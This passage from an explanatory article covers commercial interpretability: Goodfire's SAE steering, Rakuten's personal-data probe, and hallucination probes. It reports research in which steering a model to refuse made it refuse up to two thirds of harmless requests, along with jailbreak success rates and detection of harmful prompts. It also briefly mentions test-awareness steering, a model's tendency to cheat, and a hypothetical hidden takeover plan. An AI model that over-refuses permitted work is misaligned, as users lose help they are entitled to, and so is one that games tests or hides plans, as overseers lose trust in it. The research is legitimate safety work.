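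AxBench isn't a direct test of Ember. Goodfire used different models and trained its own SAEs, and Auto Steer could combine several features, while AxBench used one at a time. Wu and colleagues also acknowledged that the automatic labels they relied on often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas, which lowers the SAE's score. Prompting also had some advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions, but customers get the same advantage by adding a few tokens to a prompt.

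### A narrow range of useful strengths

Golden Gate Claude wrote fluently and kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.165. One way to investigate is to rebuild it on an open model, as a public replication did with Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models that Ember served. The replication used a published SAE that Goodfire hadn't made, and the steered model kept bringing up the Eiffel Tower.

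The tower feature was in the middle of the network, and its highest activation in the training data was 4.77. Anthropic had needed five to ten times the maximum to get its effects, which would have meant a strength of about 25 to 50 here, but Llama almost always produced gibberish above 20. The right strength also depended on the question. When asked "Who are you?", Llama claimed to be a large metal structure at 8 and produced repetitive nonsense at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

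In a systematic search, steering worked best at a strength of roughly half the usual length of the activation vector at that layer. Even at that strength, the steered model scored 0.44 on the AxBench scale over 400 instructions (with a newer model as judge), while the ordinary model scored 1.67 when instructed to mention the tower. The steered model's worst problem was fluency, because it kept repeating itself.

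Clamping the feature worked better than adding its direction because it brought more of the tower into the answers without making them less fluent. Adding the direction could make the feature too strong at tokens where it was already active. The researchers also suspected that other features were counteracting the steering and that clamping overcame this, but they didn't test the idea. Wu and colleagues had found that adding worked better with Gemma, so a developer would have to try both. Steering eight tower features in four layers at once improved the overall score only slightly.

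For a company like Goodfire, the narrow range of usable strengths is probably a bigger problem than the average score, because a slider would do nothing for most of its length and then break the model. Auto Steer could choose a strength for the developer, but the Eiffel Tower model needed different strengths for different questions, so no single setting would work for all of them.

### Steering a model to refuse

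Companies might pay for steering that makes a model refuse more harmful requests. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, a group mostly at Microsoft, tried this in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They used Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that already had a good deal of safety training.

They found the feature in a simple way. They asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and listed the features that were active while it refused, which came to fewer than 100. Then they turned up the candidates one by one on a sample of other prompts and kept the one that increased refusals most consistently. They clamped this feature at 10 or 12 and compared the results with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that told the model to think about safety:

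| | No change | System prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

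Steering clearly increased refusals. A single feature, which the researchers found with one prompt about petrol bombs, made the model refuse many other kinds of harmful request. But at the higher setting the model also refused two thirds of the harmless ones, and its maths score fell by more than half. On multi-turn attacks, where a user works towards a harmful request over several messages, the system prompt did slightly better than steering and barely lowered the model's benchmark scores.

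The steered model's benchmark scores fell because it got more questions wrong. O'Brien and colleagues found no case of it refusing a benchmark question. On MMLU, it developed a strong preference for answer C. Turning up a feature for Western philosophy lowered scores similarly, so the problem wasn't specific to safety. In one answer steered this way, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In a smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B, steering also increased refusals and lowered scores.

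One remedy is to steer only when there is something to refuse, and O'Brien and colleagues recommended more work on this. Goodfire had already built the idea into Ember. In its launch demonstration, the model's refusal feature was turned up only after the pattern of a jailbreak was detected, and Goodfire said that this made the model much more robust without affecting performance, latency or cost. If the detector is good, ordinary users never get responses from the damaged model. But the protection then comes mostly from the detector, and a company with a reliable jailbreak detector can block the request or send a fixed reply without steering the model.

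### Attempts to close the gap in 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) answered AxBench most directly, in *Steering LLMs?*. They suspected that the SAE features were better than their labels. They ran posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, through Gemma 2 9B and checked which features were active on posts with each tag. For example, they labeled a feature "baseball" if it was active on posts tagged "baseball" and on few others. They also removed features with a low output score, the measure that Arad and colleagues had proposed.

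With these features and labels, SAE steering came close to the LoRA score from AxBench. Randomly chosen features with their old labels did about as badly as before, so the selection and labelling seem to explain the improvement. Prompting still scored higher, and its score had also improved, possibly because a short label like "baseball" is easier to follow than a long automatic one.

The improvement is less useful to a customer than it sounds, because Jørgensen and Hansen began with the features and kept the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag. The concept a customer wants may not be among them. They also didn't recommend the method for products. They described feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in production, and saw more promise in using it to check what a feature means.

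Other work has improved steering by choosing the change to the model's activations differently. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) reports better AxBench-style scores than two methods that use ordinary activations, on five of six levels of a scale that teachers use to rank tasks from remembering to creating. On the "understand" level, sparse features scored 0.950, the next-best method 0.907 and Contrastive Activation Addition 0.752. So sparse features can work well for steering if their use is optimised. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) instead trains steering to mimic what a prompt does inside the model, which suggests that researchers now see prompting as steering's competitor.

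### Balsam's explanation: concepts lie on curves

In *Thinking in Silico*, an August 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, recalled that many features in the old demo didn't work at all. Those that did had a "sweet spot" of steering strength, below which steering had no visible effect and above which the model produced gibberish. Balsam attributed Ember's sensitivity to the fact that related concepts often lie along a curve in activation space, so steering in a straight line moves the activations off the curve and into a region the model never encountered in training.

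His example was the days of the week, which language models arrange roughly in a circle. We can work it through with seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. Neighbouring days are 360/7 ≈ 51.4° apart. If Monday is at 0°, Friday is four steps further on, at 205.7°:

Monday = (1, 0)

Friday = (cos 205.7°, sin 205.7°) ≈ (−0.90, −0.43)

The usual steering vector is the difference between the two, v ≈ (−1.90, −0.43). Adding αv to Monday gives these points:

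| α | Steered point | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.00 (Monday) |
| 0.5 | (0.05, −0.22) | 0.22 |
| 1 | (−0.90, −0.43) | 1.00 (Friday) |
| 2 | (−2.80, −0.87) | 2.93 |

Halfway along, the activation is near the middle of the circle, which doesn't correspond to any day. At α = 2, it is almost three times as far from the centre as the days are. Steering works best when α is close to 1, because only those values produce an activation that the model can process as a day.

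The vector also works for only one starting point. Adding the whole of v to Wednesday, at (−0.22, 0.97), gives (−2.12, 0.54), which is more than twice as far from the center of the circle as any day. The result should be Sunday, four days after Wednesday, which is on the other side of the circle. If the Eiffel Tower feature has a similar problem, that could be why the best strength changed with the question.

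Following the circle avoids all this. After a fraction t of the path, the activation is at (cos 205.7°t, sin 205.7°t), which is always at distance 1 from the centre. Halfway to Friday, it is exactly at Wednesday.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), a group of Goodfire researchers and academics, tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its activations for each answer. They then fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages and moved the activation from one day to another, either along the curve or in a straight line. The model's answer passed through the days in order along the curve, but on the straight path it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became likelier than any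 day.

They also measured how far the model's output probabilities strayed from those it produces without steering. For weekdays, the total deviation was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 on the straight path. Averaged over weekdays, months, letters and ages, it was 2.8 times as large on the straight path. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports a similar pattern in tests on artificial data, where straight steering got much worse as the curvature increased, while a curved method remained stable.

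*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that the weekday circle behaves more like seven separate points than a continuous loop. When they steered along the curve early in the network, the model's behaviour barely changed near each day and switched quickly in between. Steering was smooth only near the end of the network, where Wurgaft and colleagues had steered. The paper also found that the inside of the circle has more meaning than Balsam suggested. Prompts evenly split between two days, such as "sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved the activation 21% to 27% closer to the centre. Moving towards the centre seems to represent uncertainty, although the straight path from Monday to Friday goes much further in.

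This criticism suggests that a smooth curve through a few averages, like a straight line, can pass through regions that have no meaning in the model. It doesn't support straight steering, because if anything it implies that there are even fewer places where a steered activation is safe.

Balsam's account is plausible and fits the narrow range in the Eiffel Tower experiment. It is unproven for Ember, because the published tests used concepts with an obvious order, such as weekdays and months. It is harder to see what curve a feature for conciseness or refusal would lie on. Wurgaft and colleagues compared curved steering with straight steering, but a customer would also want to know how it compares with a prompt, since someone who wants the model to talk about Friday can just ask it to.

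Steering along curves is also less convenient than using Ember. Ember's features came ready-made from a list, while Wurgaft and colleagues had to collect activations for every value of a concept before they could fit a curve. Goodfire is working on ways to find such shapes without labels. Balsam said that steering along them had let the company control properties of protein models that it had long struggled with, such as the number of blades in a propeller-shaped protein. With protein models, at least, users can't get the same result from a plain-language prompt.

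### The withdrawal

In February 2026, Goodfire added a one-sentence notice to its old blog posts that the SAE demo interface and the API had been deprecated, without giving a reason. A note from April 2025 had described Ember as a general-purpose interpretability platform that had grown well beyond the original Llama demonstration.

Any further explanation of the withdrawal is inference. The simplest guess is that steering through the API didn't work well enough to compete with prompts, which would fit both the published tests and Balsam's memories of the demo. There are other good explanations. Goodfire had noticed before launch that its customers wanted to move quickly to newer models, and every new model needs new SAEs with new labels, so a saved variant for Llama 3.3 would have been useless on its successor. The company also gave away a large part of the product when it released the SAEs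 for both models within three weeks of the launch (Balsam, McGrath and colleagues, 2025, *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). After that, Ember's customers were mainly paying for hosting and convenience. Goodfire was a small company and may also have found better uses for its staff, since it was selling research contracts and went on to build Silico, a tool for people who train models.

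Goodfire was still interested in steering. In the same month, two of its staff appeared on the podcast Latent Space. The notes for the episode, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, describe a live demonstration of steering on Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, more than ten times as many as any model Goodfire had listed for Ember at launch.

Goodfire seems to have changed what it wants steering to do. Balsam told the podcast that steering is "cheating" as a solution, though great as causal proof. His example was a question about who should drive home when one person has had four drinks and everyone else has had eight. Models tend to choose the person who has had four. A Goodfire researcher traced the mistake to a single neuron whose activity rose with the number of drinks, but not steeply enough. Turning up the neuron corrected the answer, and the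 researcher could find no side effects.

That experiment is good evidence that the neuron matters, but the method is impractical for a product because someone would have to find a separate neuron for every mistake the model makes and hold its activation fixed. Balsam would rather have a model in which the neuron had learned the right response during training. Ember's customers couldn't make that change because they were renting a finished model from someone else and had no access to its training.

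## Rakuten's filter for personal data, and sparse autoencoders against plain probes

Rakuten, which Goodfire named as an early user of Ember, ended up with a filter for personal data in users' messages to its AI agents. The filter runs a probe on the SAE features of a small model and doesn't steer anything. Staff of both companies described it in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (October 2025) and called it the first known case of a business using SAEs to guard a language model. They also reported that the SAE features made the probe more accurate, which surprised them because most earlier comparisons had found that a plain probe on the raw activations did at least as well.

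### Training without real customers

Rakuten wanted to find and remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses before a message went any further. According to Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, one aim was to keep this data from reaching the companies that provide Rakuten's models. The filter had to be cheap to run, since it would check every message, and it had to miss as little as possible, even if that meant some false alarms.

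The companies didn't want to train the filter on real customers' personal data, so they used synthetic messages written by a language model. Goodfire had no access to Rakuten's real traffic and couldn't know in advance how much it would differ from the synthetic messages. The real messages varied more in format and length, and contained a different mix of names, addresses and other personal data.

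The finished filter handles a message in four steps:

1. It cuts the message into chunks of at most 128 tokens.
2. It runs each chunk through Llama 3.1 8B and takes the activation of every token at layer 12. Goodfire calls this model a sidecar, because it runs alongside the larger model that answers the user.
3. An SAE, which Goodfire had trained on English and Japanese web text, turns each activation into 32,768 features.
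4. A classifier uses the features to label the token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these.

The chunks are short because activations tend to grow as a text gets longer, which can throw off a probe.

Rakuten has to run the sidecar on every message, so its filter takes much more compute than a probe on a model that is already running. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, so computing all 32,768 SAE features adds about 2 × 4,096 × 32,768 ≈ 270 million operations per token, less than 2% of the sidecar's 16 billion.

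### Accuracy and cost

Goodfire tested the probes on made-up messages similar to the training data, on a mixture that included made-up messages closer to real traffic, and on real messages from Rakuten. The tests combined English and Japanese.

| Method | What it works from | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| SAE probe | SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B | Best of the probes, especially on real messages |
| Plain probe | Raw activations of Llama 3.1 8B | Lost much more accuracy on real messages |
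| Attention probes | Activations or SAE features, weighted across tokens | More robust than the plain probe, less than the SAE probe |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | The text | Equalled or beat the SAE probe |
| Llama 3.1 8B as a judge | The text | F1 score of 51%, against 96% for the SAE probe |
| GPT-5 Mini as a judge | The text | Similar accuracy at about 10 times the cost |
| Claude Opus 4.1 as a judge | The text | Similar accuracy at about 500 times the cost |

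The F1 score combines precision P, the share of flagged items that really are personal data, with recall R, the share of personal data that the filter catches:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Rakuten cared most about recall, and an F1 of 96% is consistent with recall as low as about 92%. Recall would be that low if precision were perfect (0.96 / (2 − 0.96) ≈ 92%), and the filter would then miss about one item of personal data in thirteen.

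Goodfire also measured recall directly, in two ways. An exact match means the filter marked exactly the right tokens. A partial match means it marked at least half of them as personal data of any kind. Neither measures exactly what a customer wants to know, which is whether personal data leaks. The filter gets credit for a partial match if it marks five of the eight tokens in an address, even though the other three leak. If it marks all eight and the comma after them, nothing leaks, but it fails the exact match.

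The gap between 51% and 96% is a strong argument for looking inside a model, because both scores came from the same Llama model. Llama's activations evidently held a lot of information about personal data that prompting didn't bring out. But Goodfire trained the probe on thousands of labelled tokens and only prompted the judge, and it acknowledged that fine-tuning can also bring the information out.

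The cost saving is real, but the figure of 10, for GPT-5 Mini, is more relevant than the figure of 500, for Claude Opus 4.1, because a company that would be satisfied with GPT-5 Mini has no reason to pay for Opus. Goodfire's customer page puts the lower figure at 15. A plain probe would save just as much, since it uses the same sidecar, so the saving is a reason to use probes in general rather than SAEs in particular.

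DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, was a stronger competitor. After Goodfire fine-tuned it on the same task, it equalled the SAE probe on exact matches and beat it on partial ones. That is hard to reconcile with the claim of "best-in-class recall" on the page for customers. Goodfire openly acknowledged this in the research post and wrote that in some contexts a customer shouldn't use probes at all.

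Goodfire argues for using them anyway because a company rarely wants just one detector. Once the sidecar is running, a second probe for, say, insults takes almost no extra computation and can't interfere with the first. To detect insults with DeBERTa, a company has to retrain it without spoiling what it already does, or run a second model. This is a good argument for a company with dozens of rules to enforce, but weaker for one with four kinds of personal data to find. Goodfire also said that SAE features let people check whether a probe relies on something sensible, and that its first checks were encouraging, but it didn't report them.

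### Scale and payment

Rakuten has more than 44 million monthly users in Japan and, by its own count, two billion customers worldwide. Those figures cover the whole company, while the filter runs on its agent platform. Goodfire doesn't say how many messages the filter screens or how many items it removes.

Goodfire gives no price either. It says the partnership began in 2024 and that technical staff from both companies used Ember to build and test the filter. Several Rakuten employees co-authored the research post. Rakuten may have paid for software, paid for engineers' time, or paid very little in exchange for being a public reference customer. The filter outlasted the steering API, which Goodfire withdrew in February 2026. That month, Goodfire staff were still presenting Rakuten as a production deployment in *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*.

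### Two studies in which plain probes won

An SAE computes its features from the activations, so the features can't contain any information that the activations lack. They can help a probe only by keeping it from learning the wrong thing. Suppose that every phone number in the made-up messages follows the words "call me on". A plain probe can use any mixture of thousands of directions to detect those words instead of the number, and it will then miss a number that someone types by itself. A probe that can use only a few features, one of them active on phone numbers, has fewer ways to make this kind of mistake.

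Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind expected something like this when they tried to detect prompts with harmful intent. They published the results in March 2025 as *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. Their training set had 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. They added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and turned others into harmless ones that still looked bad, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training set.

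A linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even in the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training set. A probe on about 20 SAE features did well on prompts like those in training but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had lost some information about harmful intent.

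The SAEs also helped the team find flaws in the datasets. A feature that was active on question marks was among the best at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team corrected this and similar flaws before running the comparison. The corrections helped the plain probes too, so the SAEs may have contributed to the plain probes' success.

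In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, they picked the SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and fitted a logistic regression to those features. They compared this with five ordinary methods that used the raw activations.

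In most of their tests, Kantamneni and colleagues imitated someone who tries several methods, keeps whichever scores best on a validation set, and then applies it to new data. They asked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final score. This is a stricter test than looking for tasks on which an SAE wins, because with 113 tasks some wins will occur by luck.

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of SAE probes |
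|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 training examples | Chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, slightly lower scores |
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No average improvement |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | No average improvement |
| Changed test data | Eight tasks with translated or altered text | Usually worse than logistic regression |

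(For the last two conditions, a validation set would have been misleading, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.)

One of the altered tasks, detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence, is especially relevant to a filter that has to work in two languages. One SAE feature did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. The feature wasn't active on the French phrase at all. Anthropic's bridge feature had worked in every language its researchers tried, so a customer can't assume that a feature will or won't work in a second language.

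Kantamneni and colleagues also showed that a weak baseline can easily make an SAE probe look better. When both kinds of probe used only the last token of the text, the SAE probe won on 2.2% of tasks. When the SAE probe could use each feature's highest value across the whole text, it won on 19.6%. That fell to 8.7% once the ordinary methods could use the whole text too. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the team repeatedly saw promising SAE results disappear once they had worked hard enough on the alternative.

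They did find one case in which not learning from labels helped. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, about a quarter of the labels were wrong according to a majority vote of three language models. One SAE feature seemed to respond to bad grammar. On the mislabelled sentences it was considerably more accurate than a plain probe, presumably because the probe, unlike the feature, had learned the labellers' mistakes.

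### Whether the results conflict

Goodfire knew of both studies and suggested several reasons why its result differed. The move from made-up to real messages may have been a bigger change than any in the earlier tests. Goodfire's SAE had 8 times as many features as the activation has dimensions, while most earlier ones had 32 times as many, and a larger dictionary can split one concept into fragments that transfer badly. The filter classifies single tokens, whereas the other studies classified whole prompts. Much of the text was also in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support.

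The first explanation fits the finding that the SAE probe's lead was largest on real messages. But the SAE probe was also ahead in Japanese and in the bilingual mixture on test data from the same source as the training data, so a shift between training and test data can't account for all of its lead. Such a shift doesn't always favor SAEs either, since they did worse than plain probes on unfamiliar prompts at Google DeepMind and usually did worse on the altered tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues.

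Language may explain more, because Goodfire's SAE probe did no better than its plain probe on English-only data without a shift. This agrees with the earlier studies, which used mainly English. However, the Japanese result doesn't isolate the effect of language, because Goodfire also used a different version of Llama and a different SAE for it.

The kind of concept probably matters too. Smith and colleagues noted that SAE probes did best on simple tasks for which the SAE had one very relevant feature. A phone number is that kind of concept, unlike harmful intent. In one of the few earlier successes, SAE features kept a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for searching text), which are also easy to recognise on the page.

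Another possible explanation, which Goodfire doesn't list, is that decision trees suit SAE features better than raw activations. Goodfire's main plain probe used XGBoost and its SAE probe used a random forest, both of which are built from decision trees. A decision tree tests one number at a time, such as whether entry 1,203 is above 0.4. This works for SAE features because each number stands for something, but a single entry of an activation rarely means much. A linear probe avoids this problem by adding up all the entries. Goodfire tried logistic regression, which is linear, and found that XGBoost worked better on activations. But if it compared them on made-up messages, the linear probe might still have transferred better to real ones. This explanation is at most part of the answer, because the attention probes, which do combine all the entries, were more robust than the plain probe but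 still behind the SAE probe.

So the studies don't really contradict each other. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes occasionally do better, but that nobody can reliably tell when, and Rakuten's filter could be one of those cases. A company with a similar problem has good reason to test an SAE probe alongside a linear probe and a small fine-tuned model, but less reason to pay someone to train an SAE before trying the other two.

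### Evidence from 2026

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs find the right features. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so they made artificial data from features they had chosen and trained SAEs on it. In the conference version of the paper, three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance in the data. An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well using the wrong features.

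This is a problem for anyone who markets an SAE as a list of the concepts a model uses. It matters less for Rakuten, because a classifier can work well on features that don't match the model's own, as long as they separate phone numbers from everything else.

Goodfire has also become more cautious about SAEs. In the February 2026 podcast, its staff discussed why probes on SAE features sometimes do worse than probes on raw activations, citing personal data as one example. A month later, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), Balsam and his colleague Tom McGrath explained the company's shift from SAEs towards the geometric shapes that activations form, which Balsam also used to explain Ember's troubles.

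### The pragmatic programme

Rakuten could use its filter without anyone knowing how Llama recognises a name. If most useful work can be done without that kind of understanding, fully explaining how a model works may not be worth the effort. Interpretability researchers disagree sharply about this.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, cut back its work on SAEs after the negative results. By the time it published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in late 2025, it had given up on reverse-engineering whole models. The team now picks a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finds a task that can stand in for that problem on today's models, and measures progress on the task. It also recommends "method minimalism", which means starting with prompts, simple steering, probes and the model's written reasoning, and developing more complex methods only after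 these fail.

The best argument for this approach is what happened with SAEs. Researchers spent years getting SAEs to rebuild activations more accurately from fewer features, assuming that useful applications would follow. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, the newer ones were slightly better for probing, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. A practical task would have revealed this much earlier. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives a supporting example from Anthropic, whose researchers wanted to change a Claude model's awareness that it was being tested and found that simple steering worked better than complex methods. Nanda also told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in 2025 that it would help to pick up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, provided that other safety methods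 fill the gaps.

Google's misuse probes are the sort of product this programme favours.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disagreed about what the negative results had shown. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not give better probes, because a classifier that depends on only a few concepts won't necessarily generalise better. He also argued that training a probe and using it only as a classifier isn't interpretability. On this view, when a plain probe beats an SAE, it shows that the task didn't need interpretability, which is more worrying for the field than a fault in one technique.

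Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable where nobody can collect the right examples. Suppose we want a classifier that tells nurses from professors by their biographies, but all the nurses in our training data are women and all the professors are men. The labels fit gender as well as they fit profession, so a probe trained on them could learn either one. A person who can inspect the features can delete those for gender and keep the rest. Marks and his co-workers had done this with biographies, without any data that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, and Marks conceded that the task had been easier than he thought. Another researcher doubted that the problem would come up much in practice if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

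Rakuten's case partly supports Marks, since the ban on real customer data made it hard to get the right examples, and SAE features seem to have helped. But nobody needed to understand the features to get that benefit, and DeBERTa also worked despite the ban.

Other critics object to how the pragmatic programme measures success. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods require extra resources but have to compete on the same tasks with methods that ignore the model's internals, so researchers will keep whatever performs best and drop work that explains more but scores lower. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* pointed out that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be useful for, and would have done worse work under pressure to show results within ten years.

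*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues for trying to understand networks fully, mainly because a mechanistic account makes it much easier to work out what is going on inside them. It points to progress in finding simpler circuits (groups of connected parts that together perform a task) that stay faithful to the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has set a similar goal, which he compares to a very precise MRI scan of a model. A company that needs to know why a model did something, and what else it might do, would get more from such a scan than from another detector.

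### Cammarata's argument that networks are already legible

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay that gave the ambitious side unexpected support. He had helped establish the view that individual neurons are hard to interpret because networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. He now thinks he and the rest of the field misread the evidence.

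His best-known example is a neuron in a 2014 image model that is active on both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had cited it for years as a random mixture. Cammarata looked at the pictures again and saw a V shape in all of them. The neuron is also active on the corners of pool tables, and round shapes suppress it.

Zvi's *I Can See Everything* (2026) quotes the essay at length, including a similar case from a language model. One neuron was active on the letters "pr", but also on some Bengali and on apparently random strings from web addresses. When Cammarata translated the Bengali and decoded the addresses, he found "pr" in both. He believes most of the remaining confusion comes from neurons that start detecting related things during training. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

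He backed this up with two counts. In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, he interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that, using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points, so the result depends much more on what counts as one meaning. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a more recent open model, he counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. About 90% of these sides had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

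Cammarata's best argument for studying the whole network is that each explanation makes the next one easier, as in a crossword. A concept like deception may be made up of many smaller pieces that we don't have names for yet. Looking for "deception" directly would give a blurry average of them, but someone who had already mapped the surrounding neurons could see what the pieces were. This might be most of what interpretability needs, though he called that idea highly speculative.

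If he is right, it would also matter commercially, because a network's neurons come with the model and a company like Goodfire wouldn't need a new SAE each time. The essay also helps promote Goodfire, which is a reason to wait for the technical paper Cammarata promised.

Several people at OpenAI greeted the essay as a historic moment. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball imagined developers turning down a model's tendency to cheat and watching its internal state while it works. He also warned that Cammarata could be right about the neurons and wrong about the implications. Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. Zvi pointed out that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is a comparison across different models and methods.

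IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes Nanda calling the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought Cammarata's definition of a single meaning was too loose, and several of the examples still looked mixed to him. He also doubted that anyone could guarantee a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world whenever a neuron for socks is also active, and a list of what each neuron means would not reveal this.

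Nanda's objection is hard to answer if the aim is to certify that a model has no dangerous plans, because the model's least understood part limits how reliable the certificate can be. The objection matters much less to someone selling a filter for phone numbers. The evidence also has a more practical gap. Most of Cammarata's published examples show what makes a neuron active, and Anthropic's bias test had already shown that an accurate label of that kind can be a poor guide to what happens when someone changes the model. An engineer who wants to repair a model would have to test the effects of changes separately.

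## Hallucination probes: warning users and training the model

A hallucination is text that sounds plausible but is false. An invented citation, for example, can look exactly like a real one. The usual way to catch a hallucination is to look the claim up, which is slow and expensive. A probe that detected hallucinations from the model's activations could warn users while the model was still writing. It could also provide the score developers need to train a model to hallucinate less, which is how Goodfire has used such probes.

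### Building a hallucination probe

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes probes that detect invented entities, such as names, dates and citations. An entity has a clear start and end in the text, so a probe can score it as soon as the model has written it, without waiting for the whole claim.

To get examples, Obeso and colleagues asked several open models questions that call for many facts, on subjects such as famous people and landmark court cases, and told the models to give as many specific details as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity in the answers and labelled it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers counted every entity with either of the last two labels as a hallucination.

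These labels contain a fair number of mistakes. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When the researchers planted 904 errors in passages from Wikipedia, the labelling system found 81% of them, but it also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The probe learns some of these mistakes, and they also make its test scores less reliable.

The probe is linear. It uses the activation at a layer about 95% of the way through the model to compute the probability p that each token is hallucinated. Training reduces a loss of −ln p for hallucinated tokens and −ln(1 − p) for all others.

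To illustrate, suppose a model writes "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1871". Curie was indeed born in Warsaw, but in 1867. The scores below are made up, and so is the division into tokens:

| Token | Entity and label | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Marie | Marie Curie, supported | 0.02 |
| Curie | Marie Curie, supported | 0.03 |
| was | none | 0.01 |
| born | none | 0.02 |
| in | none | 0.04 |
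| Warsaw | Warsaw, supported | 0.08 |
| in | none | 0.06 |
| 18 | 1871, not supported | 0.30 |
| 71 | 1871, not supported | 0.85 |

An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, so "Marie Curie" gets 0.03, "Warsaw" gets 0.08 and "1871" gets 0.85. With a threshold of 0.5, a warning would appear at the token "71", before the model started its next sentence.

The example also shows a problem with training on every token separately. The probe's low score on "18" would give a loss of −ln 0.30 ≈ 1.20, even though the true year also begins with 18. If only the entity's highest score counts, the loss is −ln 0.85 ≈ 0.16. Obeso and colleagues therefore start with the token-by-token loss, which gives the probe plenty to learn from, and gradually replace it with the loss on each entity's highest score.

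### Detection on long answers

The alternatives that need the least computation use probabilities the model already computes. Perplexity measures how unlikely the model's chosen tokens were, and entropy measures how widely the model spread probability over the possible next tokens.

Semantic entropy takes more work. The operator samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning, and calculates

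H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of the answers in each group. If ten answers all give 1867 as Curie's year of birth, in whatever words, H is zero. If five give 1867, three give 1871 and two give 1859, H is about 1.03, which suggests that the model is unsure. This method misses a mistake that the model makes every time.

Obeso and colleagues compared these methods with a linear probe and with a LoRA probe, which also trains a small set of added weights inside the model. These are the AUCs for two Llama models:

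| Task | Model | Perplexity | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
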